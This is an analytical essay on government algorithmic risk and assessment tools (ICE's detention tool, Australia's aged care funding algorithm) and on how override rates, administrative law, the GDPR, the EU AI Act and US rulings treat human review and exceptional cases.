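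Officers changed two-thirds of the tool's bond recommendations to detention without bond, and these changes made up 86 percent of all overrides. According to Evans and Koulish, the most common cause in early 2013 was expedited removal, a fast deportation process without a judge. The law requires detention in these cases, but the tool was still recommending bond. The second most common cause was drink-driving. Some field offices never offered bond to people with a drink-driving record, whatever their scores.

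### Fitting the tool to the officers

During 2013, ICE corrected the tool so that it automatically recommended detention in expedited removal cases. In January 2014, ICE changed the tool's scores and thresholds. A memo to field offices said the aim was to bring the tool closer to ICE's priorities and to "the actual Detain/Release decisions" that officers were making, and predicted fewer overrides.

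Take a man stopped for driving without a licence who has one recent conviction for the same offence. He has a work permit and has lived for years at the same address with his American wife. In 2013 the two offences gave him 4 points for public safety, and his flight score was −5. Both scores were low, so the tool recommended release. In 2014 he still had 4 points for public safety, but ICE had lowered the top of the low band from 4 to 3, so he was now a medium risk and the decision went to a supervisor. To detain him in 2013, a supervisor would have had to override the tool and explain why, but this was no longer necessary in 2014.

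Some of the changes favoured release. ICE gave more weight to family ties and a stable home, and less to petty theft. People with low public safety scores and medium flight risk scores now got a recommendation of release.

Between January and August 2014, officers overrode the tool in 7.6 percent of cases, down 14.3 percentage points from the first 17 months. The share of cases with no recommendation also fell, to 15.7 percent, so ICE did not achieve the drop just by leaving more decisions to supervisors. In the first 17 months, changes from bond to detention without bond had accounted for 18.8 percent of all decisions, and all other overrides together for only 3 percent. Even if those other overrides had disappeared, at least 11 of the 14.3 points must have come from officers changing fewer bond recommendations.

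Part of this improvement was real, since a tool that recommends bond where the law requires detention is wrong. The case for the scoring changes is weaker. Evans and Koulish found no sign in the documents that ICE had based these changes on what happened to people after release. ICE told the DHS Office of Inspector General that it had compared the tool's recommendations with officers' decisions for every crime category and flight risk factor. The office replied that this comparison, as described, measured whether the tool matched decisions officers would have made anyway, not outcomes such as how many people recommended for release later absconded.

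ICE defended its approach by saying the tool's main goals were consistency, transparency and closer agreement between field offices and national policy. It also said some overrides were "not only expected, but even desirable" because supervisors needed discretion. These are reasonable goals for an administrative rule, but classifying people as high or low risk also requires evidence that their risks differ.

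### Losing bond and release

In February 2015 ICE revised the tool again to match President Obama's new enforcement priorities, and the tool stopped recommending bond for anyone. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 added 14 points for flight risk, and a score of 9 counted as high. A history of absconding no longer counted, although it is more direct evidence of flight risk than a date of entry.

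The driver in the example would have benefited from one change, the new score of zero for minor traffic offences. If he had arrived before 2014, the tool would again have recommended release. If he had crossed the border illegally after that date, his flight score would have been 14 − 3 = 11, and the decision would have gone to a supervisor despite his stable home and American wife.

In 2017 the Trump administration removed the release recommendation as well, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Evans and Koulish. Even people with the lowest possible scores then needed a supervisor or an immigration judge to release them. Reuters found that the detention rate among people with no criminal history tripled afterwards. The tool may have contributed, but the administration was also changing enforcement policy in other ways, so the figure does not isolate the tool's effect.

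ICE was still using the tool in 2024. That June, HSToday summarised another inspector general's report, which found that ICE had skipped the assessment for 33 percent of detainees and had released only 3 percent of the people the tool recommended detaining. It is unclear whether ICE still uses the tool in 2026.

### What an override rate can show

The override rate is P(R ≠ D), where R is the tool's recommendation and D is the official's decision. The formula leaves out the actual outcome, such as whether a released person absconded, so the rate measures only agreement between the tool and officials. They can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake.

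Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people, 100 of whom would abscond if released. It recommends detaining 200, including 60 of those who would abscond. Officers override the tool to detain another 100 people because they have traffic offences, so the override rate is 10 percent. Five of these 100 would have absconded, the same rate as among everyone else the tool recommended releasing, so traffic offences add no useful information.

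To revise the tool, the agency could study past outcomes and find a better predictor of absconding, which might persuade officers to trust the tool. Or it could add points for traffic offences, so that the tool recommends detaining the same people as the officers do. Suppose officers override 20 recommendations after either revision.

| | Original tool | Revised using outcomes | Revised to match officers |
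|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended for detention | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Would have absconded | 60 | 80 | 65 |
| Would not have absconded | 140 | 120 | 235 |
| Override rate | 10% | 2% | 2% |

Both revisions reduce the override rate to 2 percent. The first identifies more people who would abscond than the original does and recommends fewer needless detentions. The second identifies only five more than the original and recommends 95 more needless detentions. An agency that reported only the override rate could present the two revisions as equally successful.

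The rate can also change when the tool does not. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) analysed 1.4 million ICE assessments from 2012 to 2016, covering 19 versions of the tool. It measured dissent, which includes objections by junior officers as well as supervisors' overrides. In the year after the 2012 election, the dissent rate for one version fell from 30 percent to just over 15 percent. As the 2016 election approached, the rate rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent with no change to the tool. Dissent also varied by day of the week, peaking on Thursdays and falling on Fridays.

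Koulish and Calvo attribute much of this variation to officers' politics, recent caseloads and a preference for punishment. They found that officers disagreed with the tool more often when it rated people as low risk than as high risk. But officers may also have known worrying facts that the low scores left out, and two presidential elections are too few to establish a political cycle. The evidence that the rate of disagreement can triple without a change in the tool is much stronger than the evidence about what caused the increase.

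ICE would have needed to follow people after release to find out which kind of revision it had made. It could have checked, for example, whether released people with two traffic offences absconded or committed crimes more often than others in the low band. If they didn't, moving them to the medium band only copied officers' habits. The agency released 19,586 people in the tool's first 17 months, so it had a large group to study. It would still have lacked outcomes for the people it detained, which courts also lack when they evaluate bail decisions.

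### Australia's aged care tool

Australian law does not allow overrides of funding levels in the aged care system. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much help older people get under Support at Home, the national home care programme. Liao explains in a guide for families that an assessor visits or calls and records the person's health, mobility and circumstances. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels.

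The Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, so unlike the others discussed so far, it does not produce a risk score learned from past cases. A person can still have a combination of needs that the rules handle badly, and an assessor who notices this cannot correct the result.

Assessors had expected to have that power. The department told them in its May 2025 guide that they could accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site. But officials later told a Senate inquiry that the government had made the decision to remove the override before the 2024–25 budget, about a year before the guide appeared (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?*). The legal reason, according to an October 2025 email in the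 Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), is that funding levels must follow the methods set out in the rules. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who helped design the tool, called the result a betrayal of what her working group had intended (HelloCare, 2026).

*Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports the minister's argument that assessors still have an important role because the algorithm relies on the information they record. The department adds that funds are limited and that standard rules share them out more consistently and fairly. The department's argument deserves weight because an assessor who has just met a struggling person has every reason to award more, and people who plead their case well could benefit at the expense of others. Research on bail and other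 decisions also shows that officials often make results worse when they override a formula.

But that research favours formulas whose accuracy has been tested. A commentary in Aged Care Insite points out that no studies show how well the assessments predict people's service needs or outcomes, and warns that the tool may underestimate complex needs. The department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, that it had tested the questions in 22,000 live trials and refined the algorithm using data from more than 200,000 assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

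The Ombudsman's October 2026 report concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. It recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were correct, so nobody knows how often an override would be justified.

### People with unusual needs

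In an unusual case, ICE supervisors can consider a fact that the tool doesn't use, but they can also ignore it. Of the people for whom the tool made no recommendation in the first 17 months, supervisors detained 42 percent without offering bond. Australian assessors can record unusual facts, but those facts affect the funding level only if the algorithm uses them.

The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes its author's partner, who has a brain tumour and needs physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner had been on the third of four levels under the old system, and the new tool assigned the third of eight, which brought much less support. The account is unverified, and the tool may have scored the partner's answers as its designers intended. Even if an assessor had believed that the partner would soon be unable to walk without physiotherapy,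 the assessor could not have raised the level.

The department is adding a way for assessors to reopen and amend assessments. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* says that some people had been assessed at a lower level of support than they were already getting. Editing will help if the assessor ticked the wrong box or left something out, but not if every answer is correct and the rules give too little weight to an unusual combination of needs. The assessor could then get the right result only by entering a wrong answer, which would also corrupt the data the department needs to improve the tool.

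As a compromise, the department could let assessors record the level they would have chosen, with a reason, while the algorithm's result stood. It could then look for kinds of cases in which assessors often disagreed with the algorithm and check what happened to those people. This would preserve consistency while the department gathered evidence, but it would do nothing for a person who needed more help immediately.

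Pressure for a real override is growing. In June 2026 the opposition senator Anne Ruston championed a bill to restore the override (HelloCare, 2026). In November a Senate committee also called for immediate changes to the law, according to Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The government has so far offered a narrower remedy, a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. How much this helps people with unusual needs will depend on how the department defines "exceptional" and how quickly it decides. An independent review of the tool is due to report in the first half of the year.

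## What the law requires for exceptional cases

Australia's planned review route for aged care would help people only after a decision. The right to be an exception, which Cen proposed in 2022 but which is not law, would apply earlier. An agency would have to consider whether someone might be an exception before harming them on the basis of a score, and take more care when the possible harm was greater. The rules now in force mostly require agencies to keep a person involved, and do much less to make them measure uncertainty or detect unusual cases.

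### The right to be an exception

Under the framework in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022), before using a model, an agency would have to assess the harm that each decision could cause. It would also have to justify the model by how individualised it is, meaning how much relevant information about the person it uses, and show that uncertainty affects the decision or that the official receives a meaningful account of it. *Outliers Exist*, a 2023 version of the framework, adds that none of these considerations outweighs the others.

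Making a model more individualised can make its predictions less certain. In one of Cen and Raghavan's examples, a medical model uses a patient's height and weight at every age instead of only the current figures. This gives the model more information about each patient, but fewer past patients closely resemble a new one. In the benefits office, adding features could reduce the number of past claims similar to Anna's from 1,000 to 10, the same number as Ben had.

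Cen quotes the philosopher Renée Jorgensen to explain how certain a decision maker should be. Jorgensen holds that an action that harms someone is justified only if hardly any new information would bring the decision maker's confidence below the required threshold. The greater the harm, the more resilient that confidence has to be.

If a claimant scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.30 and the score is based on 1,000 similar claims, the uncertainty range is 0.47 to 0.53, so more such claims are very unlikely to change the decision. If the score is based on only 10, the range is 0.24 to 0.76, which includes the threshold, so more claims could change the decision.

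Jorgensen's test also applies to facts outside the record, such as the letter about the closed employer. Taken literally, the test would rule out nearly every suspension, because some imaginable letter could overturn almost any score. A workable version would cover only information the office already holds or could reasonably get.

### Objections to the right

Cen and Raghavan argue that the right to be an exception concerns how an agency reaches a decision, not whether the decision is correct, so people can't avoid a decision just by claiming to be exceptions. An agency can still act on a score if it has properly considered harm, individualisation and uncertainty, and it has respected the right even if it makes a mistake. A system that recommended sentences by tossing a coin would violate the right even when its answer was correct. The right therefore helps people who can't prove a mistake,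 such as a defendant who never got the chance to show that he would have returned to court.

The reply works well for minor decisions, where a cursory check is enough. It is less convincing for serious ones, because Cen and Raghavan want the decision maker to presume that the person is an exception but don't say how much certainty would overcome that presumption. In the probation records that Kuchibhotla and Berk studied, 31 percent of the people the model forecast would be arrested for a violent crime were. A court that demanded 90 percent certainty would block most harmful uses of such a forecast, while one that accepted 30 percent would change very little.

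Another objection is that exceptions make decisions inconsistent. US legislatures introduced mandatory sentences partly to treat defendants more alike. Cen points out that when some states made the death penalty automatic for certain crimes, many juries refused to convict. Mandatory sentences also gave prosecutors more power, because their choice of charge could determine the sentence. Rigid rules can therefore move discretion to juries and prosecutors, who use it out of public view.

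This history doesn't show that officials would use discretion consistently, and most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than their risk tool when they overrode it. But the office could implement the right without giving officials more discretion over whom to review, by programming its system to refer every claimant whose range includes the threshold. It would then treat all claimants alike until review, although the caseworkers' decisions might still differ.

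Reviews also take staff time that other claimants need. Cen and Raghavan address this with a procedure for legal challenges, modelled on US employment discrimination law. Suppose the office suspends payment to the claimant with 20 employers, who has a score of 0.99:

1. The claimant shows that the office ignored uncertainty, because its training data included nobody with more than six employers.
2. The office can defend itself by showing that a better procedure would need significant resources or cause disproportionate harm to others. It might point out that its OOD detector would flag 10,700 claims, only 800 of them unusual.
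3. The claimant can still win by proposing an affordable alternative, such as a simple range check that would send 40 claims a year to a caseworker.

The procedure accounts for cost, but the people whose reviews might be delayed would have no say in the case. Cen and Raghavan want to move the burden of proof from claimants to agencies, yet the claimant still has to make the opening argument. Few claimants could do so unless the office published the training range of its tool.

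### The duty to listen in English law

English administrative law imposes a narrower duty. An authority to which Parliament has given discretion may adopt a policy, but it must not "fetter" its discretion by refusing to consider reasons to depart from that policy. The leading case is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

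The government could make grants towards new industrial plant, but its policy was to pay nothing for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. Lord Reid held that a ministry handling many similar applications could have a policy precise enough to call a rule, provided it was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". He added that the ministry did not have to offer an oral hearing. Officials had carefully considered the company's arguments, so he found no fault with how they applied the limit.

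Another judge, Viscount Dilhorne, doubted that the government should have to consider applications that were bound to fail under its policy. This seemed to him a waste of time, since people could argue for a change of policy instead. His view is reasonable for gas cylinders, which differ little from one another, but less so for claimants with the same score, because one of them may have a letter that changes the risk completely.

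The benefits office's threshold works much like the £25 limit. If the law gives the office discretion over suspensions, it could apply the threshold to thousands of claims, but it would have to consider the letter about the closed employer if the claimant sent it. The duty relies on claimants to come forward, which is difficult for those who don't know that a model selected their claim or what it got wrong. It does not require the office to measure the uncertainty in a claimant's score or to notice unusual claimants itself. Nor does it help where the law leaves officials no discretion, as with Australia's aged care funding levels.

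### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them similarly significantly. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that authorise such decisions and provide suitable safeguards. Public agencies would usually need a law of this kind to make such decisions, and the GDPR's preamble lists fraud and tax evasion as possible subjects.

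The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made it less certain in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that an agency can avoid Article 22 by having an official sign off each decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

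The referring German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. The CJEU ruled that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Article 22 therefore prohibits it unless one of its exceptions applies.

This conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Such a finding could be harder to make about a benefits office, because caseworkers can often agree with a system after investigating each claim themselves. A court would therefore need to know how they reached their decisions.

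The ruling also concerned two separate organisations. The CJEU wanted to prevent a gap in which the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA didn't have to. An agency that calculates its own scores and makes the final decisions leaves no such gap, so the ruling may apply less readily to it.

The CJEU said that when a law authorises automated decisions, its safeguards must include appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. People must also be able to get a human to intervene, give their point of view and challenge the decision. An agency can hardly minimise errors without estimating how often they occur, so this comes closer to requiring measurement than the English duty does. But a low overall error rate would not protect claimants whose circumstances are rare, and nothing expressly requires an agency to calculate a range for each score or check whether a case is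 unfamiliar.

The right to respond would help the woman whose employer closed, though perhaps only after she had lost a payment. It would do less for the seaside tenants, because each would have to challenge a fault that affects the whole town.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the GDPR in force alongside the Act. The high-risk list, in Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or whether to reduce or reclaim those benefits. It also includes some systems for policing, migration and the courts.

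Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular people or groups. These articles require developers to measure performance, but they do not clearly require a measure of uncertainty for each case. Frohnapfel and colleagues proposed their conflict ratio, the share of models that disagree with the majority on a person's case, as a way to report individual performance under the Act.

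Under Article 14, human overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires agencies to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act comes closer to requiring agencies to notice unusual cases, but it relies on the overseer to do so and does not expressly require an out-of-distribution detector. An overseer who sees only a score of 0.99 would be unlikely to recognise that the case fell outside the training range.

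Agencies don't yet have to comply with most of these duties. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It explains that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. As of December 2026, the timetable is:

| Rule or system | Date |
|---|---|
| Most bans on prohibited practices | In force since 2 February 2025 |
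| High-risk duties for new Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Older Annex III systems with significant design changes after that date | When the changes are made |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An agency that starts using a benefits model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design has until August 2030 to comply, while one that starts using the same model a month later has to comply immediately. The delay gives agencies a reason to introduce systems early and then avoid redesigning them, even if a redesign would help unusual claimants.

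The Act already bans systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act might not apply to a simple points table. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

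### Warnings and guidance in the United States

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the case behind Wisconsin's warnings about COMPAS scores, Eric Loomis argued that the judge's use of his score had denied him an individualised sentence. He had admitted fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and received six years in prison and five years of supervision. The state's supreme court rejected his argument because the score had not been the determining factor and the judge was free to disagree with it.

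According to Partnership on AI, the court required a warning, among others, that risk tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change. This alerts judges that the relation between risk factors and reoffending may have changed. But the court let judges keep using COMPAS without a Wisconsin validation study. The ruling requires a written warning and a judge who makes the final decision, but it does not require a measure of uncertainty or a check for unusual defendants.

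The court also reasoned that Loomis could have denied or explained the information in his report, and so could have checked its accuracy. Cen and Raghavan object that this put an enormous burden on him. A defendant can correct a wrong date of birth, but he can't tell from his own answers whether the training data included people like him. Cen and Raghavan also criticise the court for relying on the tool's accuracy, an average that could not show whether its score suited Loomis's case.

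Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order* summarises April 2025 guidance to federal agencies on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people. Agencies should provide human oversight and fail-safes against significant harm, and give people harmed by a decision timely human review and a chance to appeal. If an agency cannot properly reduce a system's risks, it must stop using the system.

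An agency could meet the fail-safe requirement with an out-of-distribution detector that refers unfamiliar cases to staff, but the guidance does not require one. It requires testing and monitoring but not a range for each score, so an agency might report only average accuracy. The guidance covers federal agencies, not state courts or county child welfare hotlines.

### When a scoring change acts as a rule

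US agencies must usually publish a proposed binding rule and invite comments before adopting it. Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that some software changes should go through the same process, because they can limit officials as firmly as a written rule.

The main example is a program that disability examiners at the Social Security Administration must use. It takes them through a fixed series of screens and produces the official explanation of each decision, which courts later review. In one update, the agency stopped examiners from deciding claims under a certain rule but did not amend the regulation that contains it. The agency said it wanted to keep examiners from using the rule by mistake, so this may have been a sensible correction. But a court reading an explanation could not tell whether the examiner had rejected a line of reasoning or the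 software had blocked it.

Unusual facts can disappear in the same way. If the benefits office's form had no place to record the letter about the closed employer, a court might see only the score of 0.42 and a standard explanation for the suspension.

Talbert considers ICE's removal of the "release" recommendation from its detention tool a stronger example, and cites an estimate that the change halved releases. ICE could reply that supervisors could still release people, but Talbert answers that courts look at whether a change is binding in practice. This is Talbert's argument about how the law should apply, and agencies can point to an exemption for rules about their own organisation and procedures.

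Talbert would apply the requirement only to systems that officials must use for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests. The system's design must also restrict lines of reasoning that the law allows, and those restrictions must affect the record that courts review. Minor changes, such as threshold adjustments that neither restrict reasoning nor materially affect outcomes, would be exempt.

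These conditions could exclude some important changes. Suppose the benefits office lowers its threshold from 0.30 to 0.20, and 5,000 claimants score between the two. The system would now recommend suspending all of them. If a wrongful suspension still counts as 3 units of harm, the new threshold implies that a missed overpayment counts as 12 instead of 7, because 3/(3 + 12) = 0.20. The office has made a major value judgement, but the change might not meet Talbert's conditions because caseworkers can still use every line of reasoning they could use before.

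If an agency had to consult the public on every scoring change, it might take months to correct scores that it found were too high in one town. It could instead consult the public on how much weight to give each kind of harm, then retrain or recalibrate the model without another consultation as long as those weights stayed the same.
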